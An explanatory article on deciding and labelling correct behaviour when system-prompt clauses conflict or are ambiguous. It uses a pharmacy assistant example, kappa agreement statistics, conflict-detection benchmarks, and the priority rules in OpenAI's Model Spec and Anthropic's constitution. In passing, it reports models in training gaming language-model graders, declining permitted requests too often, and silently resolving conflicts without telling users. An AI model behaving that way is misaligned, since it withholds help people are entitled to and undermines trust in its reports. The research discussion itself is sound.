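# Deciding the correct behaviour when instruction clauses conflict or are ambiguous

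## What a conflicting clause is and why it needs a label

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. Most products that use one open each conversation with a text the user never sees, called the system message (or system prompt). In it, the developer sets out what the model is for, what tone and format it should answer in, what it must refuse and what it must always mention. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rough consensus that these instructions hold for the whole conversation and override any later message that contradicts them. Models learn this precedence from training examples, not from rules programmed into the software, so how well they apply it is limited by the quality of those examples.

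A clause is a single instruction within a system message, such as a length limit or a duty to disclose something. Mu and colleagues collected the system prompts of real assistants from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service. They found an average of 5.1 clauses per prompt, counting only those that a checker could mark pass or fail ("answer only in English" counts, "be humorous" does not).

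Training takes thousands of such messages, and developers have models write many of them. Text that models write for this purpose is called synthetic training data. For *RNR* (2024), a method for teaching models to follow roles and rules, the researchers drew a random number from 0 to 8 and had Claude-2 write a role with that many rules. Mu and colleagues kept real system prompts but had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 18,497 user messages, about five that clash with each prompt and five that fit it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's written constitution to produce conversations, responses and rankings of responses for training later versions.

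A model or person writing eight rules at once can easily write two that conflict on some question a user will later ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives an example, a prompt for a virtual clerk at a healthcare startup. The clerk must never schedule an appointment unless the patient's chart records explicit consent, but must also give urgent cases the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. According to OpenAI, such prompts harm GPT-5's performance more than other models' because it uses its reasoning to try to reconcile the two clauses, where another model would pick one at random. To resolve the conflict, OpenAI changed the second rule to let the clerk assign the slot after informing the patient. This probably doesn't remove the conflict, since informing a patient is different from recording the patient's consent.

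### The pharmacy assistant

Suppose that a pharmacy puts an assistant on its website, and that a model wrote the system message. Three of its clauses are these:

- (A) Keep every answer under 50 words.
- (B) List every known side effect of any medicine you name.
- (C) Use formal language with patients.

A user asks about a medicine with fourteen known side effects. Several of them take more than a word or two to name ("swelling of the lips or throat"), and the bare list runs to over 60 words. A complete list therefore breaks A, and an answer under 50 words leaves something out and breaks B. This is a genuine conflict: a set of clauses that no single response can fully satisfy for the given user message. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, put the idea in terms of sets. Each instruction marks out a set of acceptable responses, and a conflict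 exists when the sets have no member in common. They wrote this for instructions from different senders, but it carries over to two clauses of one message:

$$R_A(x)\cap R_B(x)=\varnothing$$

Here $x$ is the user message and $R_A(x)$ is the set of responses to $x$ that satisfy clause A. Whether A and B conflict depends on $x$. For a medicine with three side effects, the list takes perhaps ten words, and one response can easily satisfy both clauses. Nobody can find the conflict by reading the system message alone, so a label has to apply to a system message and a user message together.

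A reply that names no medicine satisfies the wording of A and B but leaves the user without an answer, so the definition counts the two clauses as conflicting only if the assistant must also answer the question. Guo and colleagues had the same problem with clauses such as "never reveal the password", which a model can satisfy by refusing everything, so they added tasks in which a refusal counts as a failure.

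The second user says that she is a pharmacist, so clause C now has two readings. Its author may have used "patients" loosely to mean everybody who writes to the assistant. Or the author may have meant only patients, since the words "with patients" would otherwise add nothing, and a pharmacist should get the plain technical language a colleague would use. C is an ambiguous clause, one with two or more reasonable readings that call for different responses. The problem with C is only its wording, whereas A and B are both clear, and no interpretation makes them both fit the first user's question.

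A model can break one of two clauses even when they don't conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) calls contradictory pairs of instructions hard conflicts, and pairs that are merely difficult to follow together soft conflicts. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 if-then rules that did not contradict one another to the prompt of a text-adventure game, and the pass rate of early-2025 models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The distinction between difficulty and conflict still holds for newer models. They need more training to follow clauses they find hard, but training can't resolve a genuine conflict until someone decides what the correct behaviour is.

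### How the decision enters training

The resolution of a conflicting or ambiguous case is the behaviour that somebody declares correct for it. For the fourteen side effects, the resolution might be to give the full list and exceed the limit, or to stay under 50 words and drop some effects. Models do not reliably settle such cases on their own. The review *Prompt Governance?* (2026) collects studies in which system prompts resolved conflicts with only moderate accuracy, and in which outputs became less stable as guidelines increased in number or conflicted. A conflicting case in the training set also pushes the model towards some behaviour, whether or not anybody chose it deliberately. The label expresses the resolution in a form that training can use, and there are three kinds of label.

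The oldest kind of label is a target response. The training example consists of the system message, the user message and one complete answer, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that answer. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer their 18,497 user messages and trained smaller models on the results, so where a user message conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4o's answer determined how the conflict was resolved. A target response for the pharmacy might be a 70-word answer with all fourteen effects. The model learns the answer's tone and opening phrase along with its resolution of the conflict.

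A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is now the whole prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the other one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of it from before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the model moves probability towards $y^+$ and away from $y^-$, relative to where it started. For their 9,968 pairs Mu and colleagues kept GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones. As the others they took the worst of three attempts by a much weaker model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet picking the worst. A pair leaves open in which respect the preferred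 response is better. If the pharmacy's pair sets a complete 70-word answer against an incomplete 45-word one, the model may learn that disclosure outranks brevity, or only that longer answers win.

When a model is trained with a reward, it produces several responses, a grader scores each one, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so nobody has to write down the right answer. Guo and colleagues grade every task with a short Python program. In the pharmacy example, a program that searches for the fourteen names but doesn't count words resolves the conflict in favour of B, even if its programmer didn't realise it. Guo and colleagues chose programs over language models as graders because a model in training tends to find responses that a language-model grader scores highly but that don't do the task. However, this meant leaving out ambiguous tasks that a program can't grade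 objectively, which would probably exclude a task with clause C, the one involving the pharmacist.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Machine-learning researchers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people produce these labels rather than find them, by choosing sources, categories and whose judgement counts, and that other choices would have given other labels. This is hard to dispute for conflicting clauses, because no measurement could show whether A or B should take priority. The term "ground truth" still covers three quite different claims.

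A label can be true by construction, meaning that the answer follows from how somebody built the case. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) put one text-processing instruction in the system message and another in the user message, and each instruction applies to the other message. In one case, the system message's instruction is to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Running code for each instruction gives the exact text that a model following it would produce. The code cannot establish which instruction the model should follow, so Chen and colleagues rely on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources that puts the system message above the user.

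That ranking is a rule laid down in advance, so a label that follows from it is true by a stated rule. OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave gives every instruction a level of authority. Such a rule settles what the pharmacy assistant should do when a user demands that it ignore its word limit. It does not settle the conflict between A and B, because both clauses come from the same sender in the same message. Mu and colleagues met this problem when they adapted an older test set. They dropped the attacks in which the contradictory instructions shared one message, and noted that the right handling of such conflicts is "not well-defined". A finer rule, such as one that ranks duties to disclose above limits on style, would settle the pharmacy's conflict, and the label would then be true for everyone who accepts that rule.

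The third claim is that a label is true by agreement, meaning that the answer on which several raters converge counts as correct. What their agreement shows depends on why raters differ. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a model in which each item $j$ has one true value $\mu_j$, which raters report with some error, from a model in which each rater $i$ has their own true value $\mu_{ij}$. Adding raters brings the average closer to the truth only under the first model. Two raters who read "patients" differently in clause C may both be reporting their readings without error. A majority vote between those readings yields a label but, as Högberg and colleagues point out, conceals the variation.

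The meaning of a label can also change after publication. Högberg and colleagues recall a well-known dataset, drawn from a field guide, that classes mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its makers sensibly put every species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, but nobody recorded which species those were, and later users have taken both classes for expert knowledge. The same can happen to a pharmacy label if nobody records that B was chosen by a rule and not by asking pharmacists.

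The decider is whoever or whatever supplies the resolution. It can be the model that wrote the system message (the generating model), a program that computes the answer or checks the response, or a written specification with a rule that covers the case. It can also be a second language model (a judge model) that rules on whether a response complies or which of two is better, or a person who makes that ruling, such as an annotator, a pharmacist or the developer. Several deciders can contribute to one label. For the test set in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4o composed the conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the model answers, and two judges filtered the result.

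### Measuring agreement with kappa

Where truth rests on agreement, somebody has to measure the agreement. The share of items on which two raters give the same verdict is the obvious figure, and it flatters them, because two people who guess will also coincide now and then. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative below that. Suppose that two raters check 100 answers of the pharmacy assistant against clause B. Each says "complies" 90 times, and they agree on 84 answers. Only one table fits these numbers:

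| | Rater 2: complies | Rater 2: violates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: complies | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater 1: violates | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The observed agreement is 0.84. By chance, both raters would say "complies" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and "violates" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so $p_e$ = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. Chance accounts for 82 of the 84 agreements. If each rater had said "complies" on 50 answers and they had agreed on the same 84, chance would account for 50 agreements and kappa would be 0.68.

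Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters. In 1971, Joseph Fleiss published a version for any fixed number. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item and computes chance agreement from the pooled verdicts of all raters. If three raters are unanimous on 76 answers and split two to one on the other 24, one pair in three still agrees on each split answer, so the average agreement is (76 + 24 × ⅓) / 100 = 0.84. If 90% of the pooled verdicts are "complies", Fleiss' kappa is again 0.11.

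Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect begins to appear once the more common verdict's share passes 60%. In one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, the raters agree only on one verdict, and kappa is negative. The pharmacy raters' kappa would also be negative, at −0.11, if they agreed on 80 answers but never flagged the same violation.

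Some statisticians treat this as a defect of the measure and prefer an alternative, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.80 for the table above. For labelling clauses, the low kappa is more useful. Each rater flagged ten violations but they agreed on only two, so when one rater labels an answer "violates", the other has a one-in-five chance of agreeing. Raw agreement hides this because it also counts the many easy, compliant answers on which the raters agree. Mu and colleagues report that their GPT-4o judge agreed with their manual labels on 94% of 134 responses. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.88 if the judge and the manual labels each passed half of the responses, but 0.22 if they each passed 96%.

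## Sorting the cases and fixing which outcomes are allowed

Many cases in which clauses seem to clash don't need a decider, because the system message already settles them. A labeller can find the ones that do by asking four questions about each system message and user message:

1. Can one response that answers the user satisfy every clause? If it can, the clauses don't conflict, and the response should satisfy all of them.
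2. If it can't, does the system message give one clause priority? If it does, that clause wins.
3. Does a clause have two reasonable readings that call for different responses? If it does, the labeller repeats the first two questions for each reading.
4. Does the text still leave the matter open? Then the resolution has to come from outside the system message.

This resembles Buyl and colleagues' division of cases into consensus, conflict and indifference, but it needs only the text, before anyone has compared responses.

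Labellers need a strict test for whether one response can satisfy every clause, or they will call every hard case a conflict. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, screens for conflicts by prompting a judge model to report one only if two constraints are formally incompatible, such as one sentence and three paragraphs. A tight word limit counts only as a difficulty. By this test, a labeller who calls the pharmacy assistant's case a conflict has to show that no complete answer fits into 50 words. The fourteen side effects take over 60 words in everyday language. They take fewer in medical terms, since "angioedema" can replace "swelling of the lips or throat", and a complete list might just fit. Most patients wouldn't understand that list, so A and B conflict only if the answer must also be understandable, which no clause states but any pharmacy would surely want.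 For the pharmacist, who knows the terms, the conflict may disappear.

The pharmacy's system message doesn't rank A against B. It would if clause B began with "Whatever the length". Capital letters and words like "always" often don't establish a ranking, even when they seem to. *Arbiter* (2026), a tool that checks system prompts for clauses that interfere with each other, found four direct contradictions in the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The prompt requires the assistant to "ALWAYS use" a to-do-list tool, but its instructions for committing code forbid the same tool with "NEVER". A person would probably treat the ban as an exception to the general rule, but would be guessing what the author meant.

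Clause C, on formal language with patients, has two readings when the user is a pharmacist. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) gives four tests for finding such clauses in advance: whether the clause covers the situation, whether it covers edge cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on something unstated. Clause C fails the second test because it doesn't settle what to do when the user isn't a patient. A pharmacist asking about her own prescription would be an even harder case.

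### How well models detect conflicts

A developer with thousands of cases to sort will want a model to do it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell whether an instruction contains a conflict in *ConInstruct*. They wrote 100 short requests, such as an email asking for a product demo, and had GPT-4o add constraints of six types to each: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradict the existing ones. Six kinds of conflict are between constraints of the same type, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least ten", and three are between constraints of different types, such as a required phrase and a ban on one of its words. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. The resulting dataset has 864 instructions with one conflict each, plus a set of 100 instructions for each number of conflicts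 from one to six.

The table shows each model's detection score on single conflicts alongside its behaviour when simply told to carry out a conflicting instruction. The score is F1, which combines the share of real conflicts a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Random guessing scores about 49%.

| Model | Detection (F1) | Answers without mentioning the conflict: 1–2 conflicts | 3–4 conflicts | 5–6 conflicts |
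|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3% | 53% | 28.5% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 64% | 43% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.0% | 85.5% | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 97.5% | 94% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |

The detection scores hide many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 88.5% on five of the nine kinds of conflict, which is what a model gets if it finds all 100 conflicts and also flags 26 of the 100 instructions that have none. A developer who sorted cases this way would send many to a decider even though they contain no conflict.

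The pharmacy's conflict is between length and content, which isn't one of the nine kinds. It also appears only for some medicines, whereas the conflicts in ConInstruct are present for every input. The annotators rewrote any conflict that depended on interpretation, such as "150–200 words" against "must be brief". *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise leaves out constraints too vague to have a clear opposite. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would spot the problem with clause C. The newest model in the table dates from September 2025, and current ones probably detect more.

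### Detecting a conflict without telling the user

DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting conflicts but almost never mentioned them in its answers. He et al. used GPT-4o to sort 3,600 responses into four behaviours: answering without mentioning the conflict, pointing it out and asking the user, pointing it out and then choosing a solution, and anything else. Only the Claude models often pointed conflicts out. With one or two conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the user in 36% of cases and chose a solution itself after pointing out the conflict in 9%. With five or six, it asked in 83% of cases.

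Models also often fail to declare a conflict in the system prompt, even when they can recognise it. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal rank, such as a buyer and a seller. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses. During an ordinary task, they declared it in 22% and mentioned some tension in another 36%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models likewise recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask what the user meant. In harder settings, models also fail to notice the conflict. Given contradictory instructions about videos in *VCIFBench* (2026), they detected it in only 60 of 1,000 responses.

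He et al. tried to get models to ask about conflicts by adding a guiding prompt, which told the model to look for conflicts, carry out the instruction if it found none, and otherwise stop and ask. On instructions with one conflict, the prompt raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o asked from 1% to 96%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 7% to 82%. But when there was no conflict, GPT-4o still asked in about 40% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 28%. If one instruction in twenty contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask a question on about 43 of every 100 instructions, and 38 of those questions would be needless. A training set that teaches models to ask therefore needs plenty of conflict-free cases labelled "just answer".

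### The outcomes a label may name

A label can specify that the response should follow one clause, follow one and say so, partly satisfy both, ask for clarification, or decline. It can also mark several outcomes as equally good.

Naming a winner is the simplest option. A program can often check the result, and a model trained on many such labels can learn a consistent priority. But the user learns nothing about the conflict. If A wins, a patient reads a 45-word answer listing nine side effects and isn't told that there are five more.

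A response could partly meet both clauses by naming the most serious effects in under 50 words and pointing to the leaflet. Many pharmacists would probably prefer this to either extreme. It still breaks B, though, and the label has to state which effects are enough, because "compromise" alone is too broad. Lee and colleagues found that 35% of the responses their judge model classed as compromises leaned towards one role, and the figure was 54% with a second judge. Between buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. Some conflicts allow no compromise. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a probe that forbids the letter "r" and asks the model to put a rabbit, a raccoon, a raven and other animals with an "r" in their names in order.

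The assistant can also follow one clause and say what it left out. "Five more side effects are in the leaflet" takes eight words and lets the patient look them up. The assistant can say this without revealing the developer's word limit, which the developer may want to keep private. But this outcome is hard for judges to recognise. Among the same 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o counted 13 that pointed out the conflict and resolved it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 37.

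He and colleagues think the most desirable behaviour is to ask, since that leaves the choice to the user. That makes sense for their instructions, which stand for a user's own request. In the pharmacy example, the developer wrote clauses A and B and isn't in the conversation. The patient can say that she wants the full list, but she can't say which clause the developer would give up. An assistant that runs unattended may have nobody to ask.

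Where somebody can answer, the choice depends on what a wrong guess would cost. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do if they knew everything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds an assistant on the same principle, which estimates how much an answer would improve the result and subtracts the cost of the question. With two readings and a reliable answer, the assistant should ask if

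$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that its best guess is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong and $c$ the cost of asking. If the assistant is 70% sure how to address the pharmacist, it should ask only if the wrong tone would bother her more than three times as much as the question would. This is unlikely. If the ambiguous clause concerned a dose, $L$ would be far larger and the assistant should nearly always ask.

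The formula overstates the value of asking, because users don't always answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) simulates users who go off topic, contradict themselves or tell the assistant to decide. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that several tasks may compete for one person's attention, so an agent may do better to search for the information itself, or to ask and carry on with other work while it waits. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts "Can you provide more details?" as a failure because it doesn't identify what is missing. A label of "ask" should therefore also specify the question.

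Declining suits actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) tests agents that operate graphical interfaces and treats stopping as the right response to an instruction that contradicts itself. One such agent, UI-Venus-1.5-8B, responded correctly in under 1% of cases. The ConflictGuard method raised the figure to 44%, while success on feasible tasks fell from 74.6% to 71.4%. When a patient asks about side effects, declining is the worst outcome. Training can easily make a model decline too often, because a refusal breaks so few clauses.

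Finally, a label can accept several outcomes. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, tells its judge not to penalise an agent for choosing between two policies that lead to the same fee. This avoids penalising a reasonable choice, but it doesn't teach the model which outcome to prefer, and a preference pair made from two acceptable responses would teach an arbitrary preference. Accepting several outcomes is also unsuitable if a developer wants every patient to get the same kind of answer. Labellers can use this option to avoid deciding difficult cases, so they should have to list which outcomes they accept and which they reject.

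### Why "A wins" or "B wins" is not enough

Suppose the labelling form offers only those two choices. For a medicine with three side effects, both are wrong, because a response can satisfy both clauses. For the medicine with fourteen, a labeller who wants the short answer with a pointer to the leaflet has to tick "A wins", but under that label a short answer without the pointer is equally correct. If a full list and a short answer with the pointer are both acceptable, the labeller can still record only one, and a judge who applied that label perfectly would mark every response of the other kind as wrong.

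Cao found this in τ²-bench, a benchmark that has agents handle customer requests under a written company policy and checks each result against one correct answer. In the airline tasks, the policy lets agents offer compensation "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The agents took this to mean that they could pay only if the customer changed or cancelled, but the benchmark's correct answer was to pay even without a change or cancellation. On one such task, all twelve runs by three models failed. Ambiguities of this sort affected seven of the fifty airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on those seven and 64.5% on the rest, while the gap for the other two models was about five points. Part of the gap may come from task selection, since Cao confirmed an ambiguity only where at least one run had failed.

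The benchmark's revision is stronger evidence. The airline bans changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger upgrade to another cabin, and the policy doesn't say whether someone may upgrade and then change the flight. The maintainers revised two tasks that depend on this question, and allowed the change in one but refused it in the other. A model trained on both labels would learn from a contradiction that came from the benchmark, not from a judge.

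Agreement does fall when judges have more options. Lee and colleagues compared five judge models on 120 responses. Average kappa was 0.62 when the judges had to name how a response handled the conflict, and 0.72 when they only had to say whether it declared one. A form can therefore ask for simpler facts: which clauses the response must satisfy, whether it must say what it left out, and whether it must ask for clarification.

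Cao recommends accepting several outcomes where a policy is truly unclear, but also rewriting the policy, since one clarifying sentence would settle every task that depends on it. Developers can also clarify system messages that a model wrote for training, for example by adding "Whatever the length" to clause B. They should leave some unclear, because the trained model will also receive unclear prompts.

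## Taking the resolution from written rules

When a system message doesn't settle a case, a labeller can look in a written specification for a rule that does. OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic released in January 2026 are two long, published examples. In easy cases, labellers who apply the same rule reach the same label, and anyone who disagrees with the label can see which rule to dispute. Both documents deal mainly with conflicts between senders, though, and contain much less about conflicts between two clauses from the same sender.

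### How OpenAI ranks the senders

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. The newest version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent and honesty. The ranking of instructions has survived the change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the new text with the old one and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The exact wording below comes from the version of October 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority:

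- Root: rules that nobody can override and that appear only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies.
- System: rules that OpenAI sets, either in the Model Spec or in a system message.
- Developer: instructions from the business or programmer who builds on the model.
- User: instructions from the person in the conversation.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has thereby lifted the guideline against swearing.

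A higher-level instruction overrides any lower-level one that conflicts with its wording or implied intent. Quoted text and tool output have no authority.

OpenAI reserves the name "system message" for its own messages, so the pharmacy's text would count as a developer message. If a patient demands a longer answer than clause A allows, the pharmacy's limit still applies. If the pharmacy told its assistant to help a customer poison somebody, a root rule would override that instruction.

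A higher rule could also settle the conflict between A (under 50 words) and B (every side effect) if it favoured one of them. OpenAI's commitment that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" from its models comes close, since a list of side effects probably qualifies. But the commitment covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and OpenAI merely encourages other developers to follow it. The pharmacy is therefore free to cap its answers at 50 words, and the ranking of senders gives A and B equal priority.

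When root rules conflict with each other, OpenAI says the model "should default to inaction". This is sensible when either action might cause serious harm, but not when a patient asks about side effects.

### Two clauses at the same level

OpenAI uses order to settle conflicts between instructions of equal rank. The model must follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher one or with "a later instruction at the same authority". B comes after A in the pharmacy's message, so the model must follow B, and the label is the full list.

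A few paragraphs later, OpenAI defines the same idea more narrowly, saying an instruction is superseded if "an instruction in a later message at the same level" contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. A and B are in the same message, so under this definition neither supersedes the other. Two careful labellers could use the same page of the Model Spec and disagree, one recording "B wins" and the other "no rule applies". OpenAI probably meant the narrower wording, since it appears in the definition and the broader one appears in a summary.

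The narrower wording is also easier to justify. When a user asks for French and ten minutes later asks for English, the later request is good evidence that they have changed their mind. An example Mowshowitz describes from the newest version suggests that OpenAI thinks of the order of instructions in this way. A user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they later write that they want a lava cake despite the earlier instruction, the model orders it. If they only ask for a lava cake, the model checks first, because the request could reflect either a change of mind or the impulse they warned about. Mowshowitz would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. This justification doesn't apply when a model generates eight clauses in one pass, because their order isn't evidence of a change of mind.

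The newest version gives labellers more guidance on ambiguous instructions. Mowshowitz welcomes its longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of a request. Under it, the model should cover every likely meaning if it can and ask for clarification where needed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption clear and lets them correct it.

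Applying this to clause C (formal language with patients) gives a usable label for the pharmacist case. A formal answer in technical terms nearly satisfies both readings, and the assistant can add that it has assumed professional knowledge.

A label taken from the Model Spec should also record the version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025, adding principles for teenagers, and again in August 2026, then reorganised it in October. The October update moved the rule on controlling side effects of the model's actions (such as unintended changes to files or accounts) from root level to user level, so a label that reads "the user can't waive this" could be right in September 2026 and wrong in November. Mowshowitz reports Claude Opus's assessment that the move made no practical difference because users could already do as much, but a labeller would still have to check.

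### How Anthropic treats conflicting operator instructions

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to find the best overall interpretation of conflicting or ambiguous instructions from an operator, a business that deploys Claude and writes its system message. Claude should generally raise the problem with the user only if it has good evidence that the operator meant the user to see the instructions, or if another important norm requires it. If one instruction is more permissive and the other more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one.

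These rules don't depend on the order of the clauses, but somebody has to interpret them. In the pharmacy example, it isn't obvious whether A or B is the cautious instruction. Telling a patient about every risk seems more cautious than leaving some out, which favours B. But Anthropic's rule seems aimed at pairs such as "you may discuss overdoses" and "avoid medical topics", where one instruction allows something that the other restricts. A word limit doesn't permit anything risky, so the rule may not apply.

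Interpreting the message as a whole is more promising. A pharmacy that writes both clauses probably wants brief answers to ordinary questions and complete ones about side effects, so the assistant would give the full list. But the pharmacy might mainly want patients to read the answer to the end, and would then accept the serious effects plus a pointer to the leaflet. Both interpretations are reasonable. Anthropic's rule does help with the narrower question of what the assistant should tell the patient about the conflict. It shouldn't announce that its instructions contradict each other, but it can still point to the leaflet.

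Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened the difference. The rules are easier for a labeller to check, but the account of character is more likely to be relevant to a case that no rule anticipated.

### What lawyers do with conflicting rules

Many legal systems use three maxims to resolve conflicts between rules. The higher rule prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), as a constitution prevails over a statute. The more specific rule prevails over the general one (*lex specialis*), and the later rule over the earlier one (*lex posterior*). OpenAI's levels of authority are a version of *lex superior*, and its rule about later instructions is a version of *lex posterior*. The Model Spec's passage on applicable instructions has no counterpart to *lex specialis*.

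Letting the more specific clause override the general one suits the pharmacy example best. Clause A covers every answer, whereas clause B covers only answers that name a medicine, so B can be read as an exception to A. Answers then stay under 50 words except where listing side effects takes more. A still governs questions about opening hours, prescriptions and most medicines with short lists of side effects. By the same reasoning, Claude Code's ban on using the to-do tool when committing code is an exception to its rule requiring the tool, because that rule covers many other situations too.

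The maxim that a specific clause overrides a general one only works if all of the specific clause's cases fall under the general one. Suppose the pharmacy had written "keep answers to patients under 50 words" and "list every side effect of blood thinners". Some answers to patients don't concern blood thinners, and some answers about blood thinners go to pharmacists. Neither clause is an exception to the other, so the maxim doesn't determine the correct behaviour.

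The three maxims resolve conflicts between rules, so they don't help with the ambiguity in clause C. For that, lawyers presume that no words in a legal text are superfluous, which favours the narrow reading, in which "with patients" excludes the pharmacist. But this presumption is only reasonable if the author is careful, and a model that writes thousands of system messages may well add "with patients" because the phrase sounds natural.

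The table shows what the rules give for the medicine with fourteen side effects when the same three clauses appear in two different orders.

| Rule | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority wins | No answer | No answer |
| More specific clause wins | B | B |
| Later instruction wins (OpenAI's broader wording) | B | A |
| Instruction in a later message wins (OpenAI's narrower wording) | No answer | No answer |
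| More cautious instruction wins (Anthropic) | B, if disclosure counts as caution | B, if disclosure counts as caution |

Only one rule gives a different label when the order of the clauses changes. Under that rule, the correct answer goes from a complete list to an incomplete one because the generating model happened to write the word limit last, even though the patient, the medicine and the pharmacy's wishes are the same.

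If labels follow a rule that the last clause wins, they depend on how the generator orders the clauses. If it randomly orders a disclosure clause and a brevity clause in 1,000 system messages, about 500 labels will favour each. The only pattern for the model to learn is that the last clause wins, which few developers have in mind when they write a prompt. If the order isn't random, the result may be worse. A generator that usually ends its messages with formatting rules will produce labels that mostly favour brevity, and this will look like a deliberate policy even though nobody chose it. A labeller can easily test for this by reversing the clauses and applying the rule again, since any label that changes was determined by the order.

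The order of clauses within a single document is an arbitrary basis for resolving conflicts between them. William Blackstone reports in his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that when two clauses are irreconcilable, the first prevails in a deed but the last prevails in a will.

A rule based on clause order still has some advantages. A program can apply it, it always gives an answer, and a developer who knows the rule can put the most important clause last. It would be a fair way to label training data if the people writing the system messages knew the rule and used it. For synthetic data, this means telling the generating model to order its clauses from least to most important. The order then reflects their ranking, so reversing the clauses should flip the label.

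### A stress test of the Model Spec

To find out how often a specification leaves matters open, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched on a large scale for cases like the pharmacy one in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They tested the Model Spec because it was the only detailed specification that a company had published at the time.

They began with a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations with real users, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. For each pair, one of three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3) wrote a user request that puts the two values in tension. Since many of these requests were mild, the researchers also produced two variants of each, in which the user leans strongly towards one of the values. After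 they removed refusals and incomplete texts, over 410,000 scenarios remained. In one, which sets task adherence against business optimisation, a user has to address a board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will "definitely" save 50% on IT costs.

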